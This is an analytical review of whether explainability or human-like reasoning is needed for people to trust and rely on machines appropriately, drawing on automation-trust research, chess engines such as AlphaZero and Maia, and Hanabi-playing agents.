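# Explainability and trust in human–machine collaboration

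## What the claim says and what its terms mean

People who work with an automated system must repeatedly decide when to follow it and when to overrule it. A driver whose car can steer and brake by itself faces this decision every few seconds. In 2016, the driver of a Tesla Model S, reportedly watching a film, left the driving to the car's autopilot. The autopilot failed to identify a tractor trailer blocking the road, the driver did not react, and he died. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the truck driver for failing to yield and the car's driver for relying too heavily on the automation. It added that the system's design had allowed him to stay disengaged from driving for too long. *Autonomous Horizons* (Zacharias, Rogers and colleagues, 2019) treats the crash as a case of a person trusting a machine beyond what it could do.

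A common view is that people can make this decision well only if the system is explainable, meaning that they can find out why it does what it does. A related view is that people understand a machine best when it handles a problem roughly as a person would. These two views make up the claim examined here. DARPA, the US defence research agency, set up a programme called Explainable Artificial Intelligence to work on models that people can interpret, on interfaces and on the psychology of explanation. Whether the claim is true depends a good deal on what its terms mean, and people use several of them loosely.

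### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a machine whose actions they cannot fully check or control. This definition comes from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that it will do something important to the person trusting, whether or not that person can monitor or control it. Trust therefore requires that something be at stake. It also requires more than predictability. Employees may be able to predict that their boss will punish anyone who brings bad news, but they won't trust the boss enough to bring it. One part of the definition is harder to apply to machines. Mayer and colleagues had in mind a party that people perceive as acting with a will of its own, and it is doubtful that a lane-keeping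 system qualifies. With machines, the expectation has to rest on what the machine does and what its makers built it for.

Reliance is whether a person follows the machine's output or overrules it. In *Trust in automation*, a review that human-factors researchers still build on, Lee and See (2004) link trust to reliance through a sequence in which beliefs about the machine lead to trust, trust leads to an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour. But people's behaviour does not always match their trust. An operator may trust an autopilot and have no time to engage it, or distrust a system and have to use it anyway. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) review 22 experiments on people who take advice from AI systems and argue that a measure of trust does not show whether people follow the advice when they should.

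Trustworthiness, by contrast, is a property of the machine. It is how dependable the machine actually is for a given task in a given setting.

Overreliance is following a machine when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. They can be measured by agreement with correct advice, which is the share *a* of the machine's correct answers that the person adopts, and error recovery, which is the share *r* of its wrong answers that the person replaces with the right one. If the machine is right in a share *p* of cases and every question has exactly one right answer, the person's final answer is right in a share *pa* + (1 − *p*)*r* of cases.

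If a machine is right nine times in ten, someone who always follows it scores 90%, with an error recovery of zero. Someone warier, who adopts 95% of the correct answers and repairs 30% of the wrong ones, scores 88.5%. The warier person catches more errors but does worse overall, because each percentage point lost in adopting correct answers must be offset by nine points gained in repairing wrong ones. Yet the person who always follows the machine is not relying on it appropriately in the sense Raees and Papangelis adopt, which requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. A single score for the pair therefore may not show what the person contributes.

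Calibrated trust is trust that rises and falls with the machine's reliability in a given situation. Zacharias and colleagues represent it as a space with four quadrants.

| | Unreliable machine | Reliable machine |
|---|---|---|
| **High trust** | Overtrust: the person misses errors | Appropriate trust |
| **Low trust** | Appropriate distrust | Undertrust: the machine's abilities go to waste |

Their example of overtrust is a DC-10 that touched down halfway along a runway at Kennedy Airport, about 50 knots too fast, probably because of a faulty automatic throttle. The crew were apparently not watching the airspeed and never noticed. Lee and See's example of undertrust is paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

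The quadrants give each machine one reliability number, which is too coarse to describe the Tesla driver's case. Lee and See refine this with *resolution*, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes more capable machines from less capable ones, and *specificity*, which is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. A driver whose trust matches the car's average performance may be in the right quadrant for a whole journey except the few seconds when a trailer crosses the road.

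### Transparency, explanation and the mental model

Transparency is how far people can see what a system is doing, what data it uses and what it will do next. Explainability is how far someone can account for the system's particular outputs in terms its user understands. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review by an expert committee in the United States, distinguishes the two by time, though it also uses "transparency" as the umbrella word for both. A display shows the system's current state, while an explanation gives the reasons for a past action or recommendation. People don't read long explanations during an emergency, and the committee expects explanations in fast work to help mostly later, by improving the user's mental model of the system.

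A mental model is a person's working picture of what the machine can do, when it fails and what it will do next. It need not include how the machine works. A driver who has learned that her car fails to detect lane markings when the sun is low has a useful mental model, even if she knows nothing about the software.

An explanation is faithful if it describes what produced the output rather than just giving a plausible reason for it. The difference is easy to miss because faithful and unfaithful explanations may read equally well. The National Academies committee cites experiments in which explanations increased people's trust without giving them any new information.

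A human–machine team is a set of people and machines that share a goal and depend on each other's actions to reach it. Sharing the goal is the harder part. According to the *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, many of the automation-related airliner accidents of the 1990s happened when the crew and the flight computer were pursuing different goals. For example, the crew might be trying to hold the glide path for landing while the computer was breaking off the landing.

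### Cognitive congruence and its fallback

*Autonomous Horizons*, a study for the US Air Force, states the claim most clearly in its third chapter. Its lead author, Greg Zacharias, was the Air Force's chief scientist from 2015 to 2018. The chapter starts with a list of barriers to trusting autonomous systems and credits several of them to the Defense Science Board, whose own list overlaps with the chapter's but is not identical.

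| Defense Science Board | Zacharias and colleagues |
|---|---|
| The machine senses and reasons unlike a person | The machine does not approach the problem as a person would, so people worry that its method is faulty |
| Little awareness of its own state or surroundings | The same |
| Low observability, predictability, directability and auditability | Low transparency and traceability |
| Little mutual understanding of common goals | The same, with task constraints and roles |
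| Ineffective interfaces | No natural two-way communication through speech, tone or gesture |
| Systems that learn | Too little joint training and practice |

Two of the differences matter. The first is in the third row, where the Defense Science Board asks that teammates be able to see the machine's current state, anticipate what it will do, step in to correct or stop it, and afterwards read a comprehensible record of the reasoning behind its decisions. Only the record is an explanation in the ordinary sense. Zacharias and colleagues treat the whole row as part of the machine's ability to account for its assumptions, data and methods, which shifts the emphasis of the whole list towards explanation. The second is in the last row, where they list joint practice instead of the Defense Science Board's problem of machines that change with experience, which practice alone does not solve.

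The first remedy Zacharias and colleagues propose is cognitive congruence, the match between how a machine and a person represent a problem and work through it. (The AI researcher Donald Michie called a related idea the "human window".) They derive it from an account of how people make sense of events. In this account, people read one thing as a sign of another, and what they read depends on a frame, a remembered template for a familiar kind of situation. For example, a traffic jam means being late for work on the morning commute, but late for dinner on the way to a restaurant.

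A person and a machine that share a frame can interpret an event the same way. They can also reach the same conclusion from different evidence, as when a pilot smells smoke and a sensor detects heat. If their conclusions conflict, they at least concern the same situation, and the team can try to resolve the conflict. Without a shared frame, the team may not notice the conflict. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whom the chapter quotes, expects this kind of trouble between self-driving cars and pedestrians, because the cars do not follow the unwritten rules of the street.

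Zacharias and colleagues leave open exactly what a frame is and how a person and a machine could come to share one. They cite theories of meaning to link congruence to trust, but no experiment that varies congruence and measures trust. They also allow that congruence may be unachievable. In that case they rely on transparency instead, and the machine may work in its own way as long as the person can follow its assessment and reasoning as an auditor follows a trail of records.

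### The argument in steps

Zacharias and colleagues do not set their reasoning out formally. Reconstructed, it runs as follows.

1. To work well with a machine, a person must follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.
2. To do that, the person must be able to judge how likely the machine is to be right in the situation at hand.
3. That judgement requires an accurate mental model of the machine.
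4. A person can form an accurate mental model only by grasping how the machine arrives at its outputs.
5. There are two ways to grasp this. Either the machine works as the person would, so that the person's own thinking serves as a guide, or an explanation lays its workings open.
6. So where congruence is missing, people have good grounds to trust a machine only if it is explainable.

The strength of the claim depends almost entirely on the word "only" in step 4. On the strong reading, which keeps the word, warranted trust requires explanation whenever congruence is absent. The weak reading drops "only" and treats explanation as one of several grounds for trust. Zacharias and colleagues sometimes write as if they held the strong reading, as when they say that a system unable to explain itself will struggle to win trust. But their recommendations fit the weak reading better, since they include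 training, interface design and the machine's awareness of its own limits alongside transparency.

Lee and See give the weak reading its best support. They sort the grounds for trust in automation into performance (what the machine does and has done), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Explanation bears mainly on process, but a person can also infer something about process from watching performance, as the driver with the low sun did. Lee and See also hold that trust guides reliance when a complete understanding of the automation is impractical. If so, the strong reading requires understanding in situations where people have to rely on trust because they lack that understanding. Lee and See do not treat the grounds as interchangeable, though, since trust tends to be robust when it rests on several of them and fragile when it rests on one.

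The UK Ministry of Defence's *Human-Machine Teaming* (2018), a concept note for the British armed forces, contains a similar list: mechanical understanding of the system, its predictability, familiarity with it, and the context of use (for example, people drive more cautiously on icy roads). Only the first concerns how the system works.

Such lists are limited as evidence against the strong reading because they describe what makes people trust machines, which can differ from what gives them good reason to. Familiarity, for example, may make a driver comfortable with an autopilot after a thousand uneventful miles, even if no trailer crossed the road in any of them. A defender of the strong reading can argue that a track record supports trust only in situations like those it covers, and that judging whether a new situation is like them requires knowing something about how the machine works.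 The dispute is over whether testing, monitoring and a well-marked boundary of safe use are enough to make that judgment without an explanation.

### Early objections

The chapter reports an objection from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, who asked in 2016, "How important is the interpretability of your taxi driver?" Passengers take taxis every day without knowing how the driver reasons. Zacharias and colleagues reply in a footnote that this works until the driver takes you to the wrong airport. In the main text, they argue that in many applications people need to understand and correct a decision more than they need the best possible one.

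The taxi does count against the strong reading, but less than it seems to. A passenger has external grounds for trust, such as the driver's licence and the trade's record. Lee and See likewise observe that people trust engineers because of the education and regulation behind the role. The driver is also human, knows what an airport is for, and can answer questions on the way. Step 5 already allows for this kind of congruence. A machine that reasons in an alien way and has no licensing authority behind it would be a harder test of that reading.

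A second objection in the chapter concerns congruence. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist by simple pattern matching and substitution, and many users credited it with an understanding it did not have. Zacharias and colleagues warn designers against systems that seem too human, because users will overestimate them. At one point they describe this danger as too much transparency, which is odd because they have just cited work suggesting that human-like robots can hide a machine's limitations. The latter description fits ELIZA better, since people formed a false mental model of the program because it conversed like a therapist. Image classifiers can also mislead people who assume that a machine sees as they do. Suitably chosen noise can make a classifier mislabel a picture that no human viewer would get wrong, and these people will not expect that failure.

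### Complexity, vulnerability and change

Three properties of modern systems make different steps of the argument harder to defend. Complexity affects step 5. When the reasoning behind an output is too long or too strange for the user to follow, a full explanation doesn't help them, and a short one leaves out most of what happened. The National Academies committee doubts that anyone can explain some deep-learning systems at a causal level.

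Vulnerability to attack makes step 2 harder, which is judging how likely the machine is to be right at this moment. An opponent can poison the data a system learns from, or craft an input that makes it fail, and so create situations that its good record does not cover. The Defense Science Board noted that most commercial systems had not yet faced a motivated adversary, and it recommended using red teams, which attack a design as an enemy would, at every stage from concept to use.

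Step 3 is at risk when the machine learns or its maker updates it, sometimes remotely and with little notice, because an accurate mental model then goes out of date. Tests go out of date for the same reason. The Defense Science Board suggests giving human teammates a history of the system's training and experience, like a soldier's service record, so they know what to expect, or having people and machines rehearse missions together.

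Four questions put the argument to the test in any particular case.

1. Could people predict what the machine would do, and where it would fail? Step 3 depends on this, whatever the source of their mental model.
2. Did any explanation reflect how the machine worked? If it was merely plausible, it cannot do the work that step 5 assigns to it.
3. Did people rely on the machine more wisely, adopting its correct answers and repairing its wrong ones? Higher trust alone does not count.
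4. What else gave them grounds for trust? If testing, a track record, a guarantee or the power to intervene was enough without an explanation, the "only" in step 4 is false for that case.

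## Chess engines that people can and cannot follow

Chess is useful for testing whether a machine must handle problems as a person would for people to be able to work with it. The best programs play far better than any human, ratings measure each player's strength, and online sites have records of people's moves in hundreds of millions of games. Donald Michie developed his idea of the "human window" using chess endgames.

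### The human window

Michie's main example was the ending of king and queen against king and rook. The side with the queen can nearly always force a win, and masters ordinarily manage it against human opponents. Kenneth Thompson of Bell Laboratories had a computer work backwards through all of the about four million possible positions to find the best move in each. He then loaded the moves into what Michie (1985), in *Human Window on the World*, called a gigantic look-up table. At a conference in Toronto in 1977, the former world correspondence champion Hans Berliner and the Canadian champion Lawrence Day tried many times to win with the queen against the table's defence, and failed. ChessBase's *How God plays chess* describes a similar failure at a tournament in New Jersey, where top players said the win was easy but could not achieve it.

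Berliner and Day wanted to know the key ideas behind the defence. In a passage quoted in van Emden and Vellino's *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, Michie explains why they could not learn these from the program or from Thompson. The table paired positions with moves and contained no goals or themes, such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board, so the masters had only the moves to learn from. "The program has no conceptual interface," he wrote. The masters' failure to win does not by itself prove that the program lacked one, since a program that defended equally well for reasons they could follow would have been just as hard to beat.

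Programs can produce the same perfect play while differing greatly in how much they store and how much they calculate. Van Emden and Vellino describe four such programs for this ending.

| Program | What it stores | What it calculates | Can a person follow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-up table | A move for every position | Almost nothing | A person can carry it out but cannot see the point of the moves |
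| Rules that match types of position to moves | A moderate number of rules | Which type the position belongs to | Yes |
| Rules that match types of position to a subgoal | Fewer rules | A short search for a way to reach the subgoal | Yes |
| Full search | The rules of chess | Every line to the end of the game | A person can understand it but cannot carry it out |

The human window is the middle of this range, where a person can both understand the program and carry it out. Programs that store too much or calculate too deeply fall outside it, at opposite ends. Michie thought researchers should first find out whether a task has such a middle and, if it does, build the program there.

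In the 1970s the steel company Hoogovens automated a mill in which a series of rollers, each faster than the last, pressed hot slabs into thin sheet. The computer's performance disappointed the company, so it kept the operators as supervisors who could override the machine. The operators could not understand how the line behaved under computer control. At first they were tempted to step in when it was running well, and once they had learned to stand back, they failed to step in when they should have. They went from underreliance to overreliance without reaching calibrated trust. Van Emden and Vellino retell the case from a magazine report and give no figures. It shows that these operators did a poor job of supervising a process they did not understand, though a dependable fault alarm might have helped them as much as understanding would.

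Thompson's table counts against the strong reading of the claim, which would require an explanation here. Nobody could explain or predict the table's moves, yet a player had excellent grounds for following them because the computer had checked every position. Few tasks can be checked this completely. Van Emden and Vellino cite one estimate that a table for the whole game of chess would need about 10⁵⁰ entries.

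### A learner that can teach

Michie (1982), in *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning*, added intelligibility to the user to the usual aims of machine learning, which were more accurate, more plentiful and cheaper information. In 1988 he turned intelligibility into a test with three criteria, which Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues set out in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*. A weak learner makes better predictions as it gets more data. A strong learner also states what it has learned in symbols, such as logical rules. An ultra-strong learner must also teach its rules to a person, who then does better than someone who has only studied the same data. The last criterion measures the person's performance, so an explanation that sounds good but does not improve that performance fails.

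Muggleton and colleagues ran this test with Metagol, a system that derives logical rules from examples. They measured how accurately people classified new cases after studying a rule briefly, without looking at it again. Participants could not work out a relational concept from the examples alone, but they could correctly apply the rule that Metagol had derived. So people can struggle to discover a concept but easily use it once it has been stated.

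The wording of the rule also matters. In one of their illustrations, John has relation *p* to Harry if John is *p1* of someone who is *p1* of Harry, where *p1* means "father or mother of". Readers who recognise *p1* as "parent" see at once that *p* is "grandparent", but others have to work through the symbols. In a separate experiment, Muggleton and colleagues found that both such nameless intermediate concepts and a program's complexity affected how well people understood it.

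In *Machine intelligibility and the duality principle*, Muggleton and Michie (1996) call an interaction with a machine intelligible if the concepts the machine uses are equivalent to some of the person's own. They add that both sets of concepts may grow. Designers can therefore make a machine intelligible either by building it to use concepts people already have or by teaching people the concepts it uses.

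### How a modern engine chooses a move

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in the 2010s, learned chess by playing against itself. Leela is its open-source counterpart. Both contain a neural network that takes in a position and returns an estimate of who will win and a probability for each possible move, which serves as a first guess at which moves are worth considering.

The engine then searches by following a promising move, a promising reply and so on until it reaches a position it has not yet evaluated. The network estimates the value of that position, and the engine uses the estimate to update the average value of every move that led there. It repeats this many times, returning most often to moves that have scored well and sometimes exploring moves it has hardly tried. It usually plays the move it has visited most. Stockfish, the leading traditional engine, searched far more positions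 and, as of 2020, scored them with rules that human experts had written. It has since adopted a neural network as well.

An AlphaZero-type engine lies outside Michie's window at both ends. Its knowledge is stored as numerical weights that nobody can read as rules, and its search covers more lines than a person could follow. Telling a player that a move ranked first in the search is accurate but gives no reason for the move. The move's score is an average of the network's estimates, which themselves need explaining.

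An engine's main line accurately records part of its calculation, but it does not explain the move in terms a player would use. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) shows a position in which most players would capture on h5 with the rook and continue their attack on the kingside. AlphaZero instead plays its queen to c1. The main line runs for eight moves and ends with a better position for White. A player who reads it still needs to be told that White is regrouping the pieces on the other side of the board, an idea that human commentators had to supply.

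Some moves may have no short explanation. Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, point out that evaluating game trees in general is believed to lie outside NP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. This claim is about games in general, and many chess positions do have short explanations, such as a forced mate in two. But it gives a reason to doubt that a designer can always supply a short explanation.

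An engine's long record of beating everyone is a good reason for players to follow its advice in ordinary positions, although superhuman Go programs have lost to opponents who found a blind spot. The record is less helpful to a player who takes one recommended move and must then continue alone. Hamade and colleagues report that people commonly play an engine's move and then find that they cannot follow it up.

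### Maia, an engine that predicts human moves

McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, took the first of the two routes. They measured how often an engine picks the move a human player made in the same position. Their data came from the website Lichess, where the average rating is about 1,500. They sorted games by the players' rating, from 1,100 to 1,900, and tested engines on roughly 500,000 positions at each level. They excluded the opening moves, which many players know by heart, and moves made with less than 30 seconds left on the clock.

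Maia is a chess engine with a neural network like AlphaZero's, trained on human games. Each of its nine versions learned from 12 million games between players of one level to predict the next human move instead of finding the best one.

| Engine | Best match with human moves | Rating of the players it matched best |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, searching 15 levels deep | 41.1% | 1,900 |
| Leela, strongest version tested | 46.0% | 1,900 |
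| Maia, trained on players rated 1,100 | 50.8% | 1,200 |
| Maia, trained on players rated 1,900 | 52.9% | 1,900 |

Even Maia's worst result was about as good as Leela's best. It came when the version trained on players rated 1,900 predicted the moves of players rated 1,100. Each version of Maia did best on players close to the level it was trained on, whereas each version of Leela matched players of all levels about equally well.

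Developers often adapt an engine for weaker players by limiting how far ahead it searches. This makes it easier to beat but no more like a person. Every version of Stockfish, however shallow its search, matched the moves of strong players better than those of weak ones. A machine that performs at a person's level may therefore still make mistakes where the person would not expect them.

These figures measure how well a machine predicts people, but someone working with a machine has to predict the machine. As a rough estimate, a player rated 1,900 who assumes that the engine will choose the same move he would should be right about 53% of the time with Maia, 46% with Leela and 41% with Stockfish. On this estimate, an engine that plays more like a person is easier to predict, but a player's own thinking is a poor guide even to Maia. Some of the wrong guesses are unavoidable, since players of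 the same rating often choose different moves. People might also learn to predict an engine in other ways, such as by watching it play, but McIlroy-Young and colleagues worked from recorded games, so their results do not cover this.

It is also doubtful that Maia thinks like a person. Chess players look ahead at least a little, but Maia predicted their moves 5 to 10 percentage points more accurately when it did no search. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025), which uses Maia as its baseline, also criticises it for not explicitly modelling the thinking behind human moves. The paper's reported gain of 25% suggests that modelling players' behaviour more explicitly improves prediction. Maia thus matches what people do but falls short of cognitive congruence.

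Human-like play may make a machine's mistakes harder for its partner to catch. Maia predicted human moves of nearly every quality, including blunders, better than Leela did. If a machine tends to go wrong where its user would, the user will find its mistakes natural and let them through. Agreement with correct advice could then rise while error recovery fell. Nobody has measured this with Maia, but the possibility is a reason not to assume that human-like play is better in every respect.

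### Strong engines with weaker partners

Hamade and colleagues tested what happens when a strong engine has to share a game with a weaker player. In both formats they used, a strong engine and a weak one played as a team against another such pair.

In the *stochastic tag team*, a coin flip before each move decides which of two teammates makes it, and the teammates may not consult each other, so the strong engine must avoid positions that only it could handle. In *hand and brain*, a variant that grandmasters also play, the strong engine is the "brain" and names a type of piece, such as a knight. The weak engine is the "hand" and chooses which knight to move and where. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that when he is the brain for a weaker hand, he often chooses a move that suits his partner over the best one.

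Both teams had the same weak player, the version of Maia trained on games by players rated 1,100, who are around the 20th percentile on Lichess. The opposing team's strong engine was always Leela. Hamade and colleagues built three engines to replace Leela on the other team.

- The *tree* engine is Maia with a search added, so it looks ahead using a weak player's judgement.
- The *expector* has a model of every other player in the game. It considers who might move next and picks the move with the best average chance of winning over the next two turns. In hand and brain it does the same for the moves its hand might choose.
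- The *attuned* engine is Leela after further training in one of the two formats, with Maia as its partner.

All three engines beat Leela's team in both formats. Counting a draw as half a win, the expector took 66.5% of the points in the tag team, and the tree engine took about 60% in hand and brain. In ordinary one-on-one chess against Leela, the expector scored 14% and the tree engine 0.5%. So their advantage came from how they affected the weaker players, not from their own strength.

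In the tag team, the expector's own moves were slightly worse than Leela's, lowering its winning probability by an average of 1.37 percentage points, compared with 1.16 for Leela. But its weak partner's moves lowered it by 3.37 points, compared with 4.21 for Leela's partner. The weak partner made fewer or smaller mistakes, which more than made up for the expector's slightly worse moves.

Hamade and colleagues define an action as interpretable if a weaker player can find an effective way to continue from it. This definition doesn't require the engine to explain its moves, and it addresses the problem of the player who cannot follow them up. But the results only partly fit the definition, because some of the gain came from steering play into positions where the opposing Maia would make mistakes. In hand and brain, the tree engine's choices made its own partner play slightly worse than it would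 have played alone, and the team won because its opponents made larger mistakes. Skill at causing an opponent's mistakes does not help a driver who takes over from an autopilot.

Hamade and colleagues used models of people as the weak players and left tests with human players for later work. In the test closest to human play, they paired the expector with 23 copies of Maia, each adjusted to imitate a particular Lichess player. The expector had only a general model of players at about that level. It clearly beat Leela's team in 18 of the 23 cases, but its median score fell to 53.3%. Engines built for Maia lost when their partner was a weakened Stockfish that played at the same level in a different style. If a strong engine needs a good model of its partner's style, a real person, who gets tired and changes habits, may be harder to accommodate than any of these models.

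The study is weaker evidence for human-like machines than it first seems. When Hamade and colleagues replaced the strong engine with Maia itself, the weak player had the most similar teammate possible, but the team lost. The expector, which was the best of the three in the tag team, evaluates positions with a strong engine and takes its partner's habits into account without imitating them.

### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's concepts

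Schut and colleagues investigated whether AlphaZero uses concepts that human players lack and whether people can learn them, publishing the study first as a preprint and later in *PNAS*. They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activations, the list of numbers it produces when it processes a position.

1. They collected positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. One version was 75 rating points stronger than the other, so these positions were likely to involve something AlphaZero had learned late in training.
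2. For each position they ran the search and took the line AlphaZero preferred, along with several lines it had rejected.
3. They looked for a direction *v* that could account for the preference. If *z*⁺ stands for the activations at one step of the preferred line and *z*⁻ for those at the same step of a rejected line, the product *v*·*z*⁺ had to be at least as large as *v*·*z*⁻ at every step. (For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed.) Among the directions that met this condition, they took the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which removes whatever the concept does not need.
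4. They tested whether another network could learn the concept. The "student" was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the right move in fewer than a fifth of the positions that best exemplified the concept. It trained on some of these positions and then faced others it had not seen. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
5. They tested whether the concept was new to people. They compared how well they could reconstruct *v* from 17,184 positions in AlphaZero's games and from the same number in human games, and kept only the concepts that AlphaZero's games captured better. This removed another 27.1% of those that were left.
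6. They turned the remaining concepts into chess puzzles for four top grandmasters. The grandmasters first tried to solve puzzles on their own, then studied AlphaZero's moves in other examples, and then tried new puzzles.

Fewer than 2% of the candidates passed both filters. Many of the rest were already familiar or applied only to a single position, so failing a filter does not mean that a candidate was beyond human understanding.

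All four grandmasters chose AlphaZero's move more often after studying the examples than before. Their comments also suggested that they understood the plans. Schut and colleagues write that the concepts often combined familiar ideas in ways that go against the usual principles of good play. They suggest that people learn early which ideas belong to which kinds of position, and that AlphaZero never acquired those habits.

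The sample was only four players, and all four would have improved one time in sixteen even if the examples had taught nothing and each player had been equally likely to get better or worse. The study compared the players with their own earlier scores, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to AlphaZero's style in general. This is a real possibility because student networks trained on one concept also improved somewhat on unrelated positions. Schut and colleagues also chose players who were among the best in the world, partly for their ability to generalise from a few positions, so an average club player might not see the idea behind a strange queen move.

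The grandmasters saw positions and moves and worked out the ideas for themselves, so they did not receive an explanation in the usual sense either. The examples came from AlphaZero's own activations and search. In tests on concepts with human labels, strengthening a concept's direction in the network made AlphaZero's moves fit the concept better, which is some evidence that such directions help to produce the moves. It does not show that the idea a grandmaster formed was the same as the one in the network. The puzzles also rewarded agreement with AlphaZero, so they could not show whether the players had become better at noticing when it was wrong.

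Even with these limits, the study counts against the claim that a machine must handle problems in a human way before people can follow it. If that were true, the grandmasters should have gained nothing from plans that break with human principles. They seem to have gained something, as did the participants who could use Metagol's rule without being able to discover it. An expert with time to study can learn a machine's unfamiliar way of working, but the operators at Hoogovens had to judge the machine while the steel was moving.

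### New words for machine concepts

Schut and colleagues acknowledge that communicating a machine's concepts may require new language, a problem they avoided by relying on the grandmasters' skill. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose coining new words, some for human concepts that machines need to learn and others for machine concepts that people need to learn. (Been Kim co-wrote both papers.) They assume that people and machines have different concepts. If so, describing a machine in existing words will often force its concepts into human ones that do not quite fit. They think a good new word is general enough to be useful in many situations and specific enough to convey something precise.

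This has some support from Muggleton and colleagues, who found that people understood rules differently when the intermediate steps had no familiar names. But the readers in that illustration could translate *p1* into "parent", a word they already knew. A really new machine concept has no such translation, and a label for it would mean nothing to people until they had seen enough examples to learn how to use it.

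Hewitt and colleagues' demonstrations use language models and concern control more than understanding. One new word lets a user set the length of the model's answers, and another makes the answers more varied. People already understand length and variety, so these words mainly convey human concepts to the machine. Conveying the machine's concepts to people is harder, and showing that it works would require a test like Michie's, in which people learn a word for one of those concepts and then predict or correct the machine better than people who have seen only the examples.

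## Machine teammates in cooperative games and simulated rescues

The grandmasters who learned from AlphaZero could study its moves at their own pace, and AlphaZero never had to adjust to them. Two cooks in a small kitchen, by contrast, have to act at the same time, and the best next step for each depends on what the other is about to do. If one of the cooks is a machine, it and the person must each quickly predict what the other will do. Hamade and colleagues' chess engines for weaker partners had a milder version of this problem because only one teammate moved at a time.

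### Self-play and private conventions

Self-play, the method AlphaZero used to learn chess, trains a program only with copies of itself. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses two small examples to show why self-play works less well when the program has to help people.

In the first example, the program and the person are opponents. The program assumes that the person will play perfectly, so it picks the branch that guarantees it at least 3 points. The person makes a mistake and the program gets 7. In the second example, they share a score. The program again assumes perfect play and picks a branch worth 8 points, but the person replies differently and they get 1 point, the worst result available. The assumption was wrong in both examples, but it led to a lower score than predicted only when the two were cooperating.

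Self-play also leads the copies to develop private conventions, which are shared signals that an outsider cannot understand. Many such conventions are possible in the card game Hanabi. Players work together to build five piles of cards, one per colour, each in order from 1 to 5, but they can see only their partner's cards and not their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of a limited number of hints to point out all the partner's cards of one colour or number.

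A perfect game of Hanabi scores 25, and three wrong plays end it early. Because a hint conveys so little, good players give it extra meaning. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that learned to hint "red" or "yellow" to signal that the partner's newest card was playable. This works between copies of the same agent because they went through the same training, but a human partner given the hint "red" learns only which cards are red.

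Even other programs cannot interpret such signals. In *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), learning agents from separate training runs scored barely above zero when they played together. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), by Siu, Peña and colleagues, collects published average scores for two-player games, and some of those scores appear below.

| Agent | With a copy of itself | With unfamiliar programs | With people |
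|---|---|---|---|
| SAD (learned) | 24.0 | 3.0 | – |
| SAD with an extra training task | 24.0 | 21.1 | 9.2 |
| Other-Play (learned) | 24.1 | 22.5 | 15.8 |
| Intentional AI (hand-written rules) | 12.6 | 13.8 | 15.0 |

The testing conditions varied, so small differences mean little. The second row is the most informative. The extra task of predicting which of its own cards were playable made SAD a good partner for unfamiliar programs but still a poor one for people. Intentional AI, whose rules come from principles of human conversation, did better with people than with itself. For comparison, pairs of people on one Hanabi website average 17 points, according to *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021).

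### Which partner people preferred

Other-Play is a training method meant to discourage agents from relying on arbitrary private conventions. Hanabi's colours are interchangeable, so one pair of players might use red to mean "play your newest card" while another uses blue. Siu and colleagues compared Other-Play with SmartBot, the strongest rule-based agent of the time, which follows conventions common among human players.

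The 29 participants played three games with each agent without knowing which was which. Team scores did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.71), though a study of this size could have missed a modest difference. But participants preferred SmartBot, trusted it more, found it easier to understand and more reliable, and thought it the better player. They were split only on which agent demanded more mental effort, and their comments suggested that Other-Play often seemed undemanding because they had given up on it. After Other-Play ignored several hints, one participant complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away."

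Three participants did very well with Other-Play. Each scored 24 points in at least one game, and over three games they totalled 57, 68 and 70 points with it, against 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot. Yet all three gave the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. Judged by score, they undertrusted Other-Play. But they had played only three games with it, and players who cannot tell why a partner succeeds have little idea whether it will succeed again.

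The 19 players who considered themselves experts rated Other-Play much lower than the 10 novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts make decisions by recognising familiar situations, and that they cannot use this skill with a partner whose actions they cannot interpret.

A larger experiment complicates this apparent support for the view that a machine should work as a person would. In *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) had 241 people each play with two of eight agents. Agents trained by *off-belief learning* received some of the highest ratings for teamwork. The basic version of these agents acts only on what the game reveals and reads no hidden meaning into a partner's moves. More advanced versions each assume that the partner plays like the version before.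 None of them imitated human games, yet people rated them above the rule-based agents. They were also among the strongest players, so their lack of private conventions may not fully explain their ratings.

The 2025 participants rated SmartBot and Other-Play about equally. Siu and colleagues present this as support for their earlier result, but it does not match the clear preference they found in 2021. Most of the 2021 players were experienced, and the novices among them rated the two agents similarly, so a less experienced group in 2025 might explain the change.

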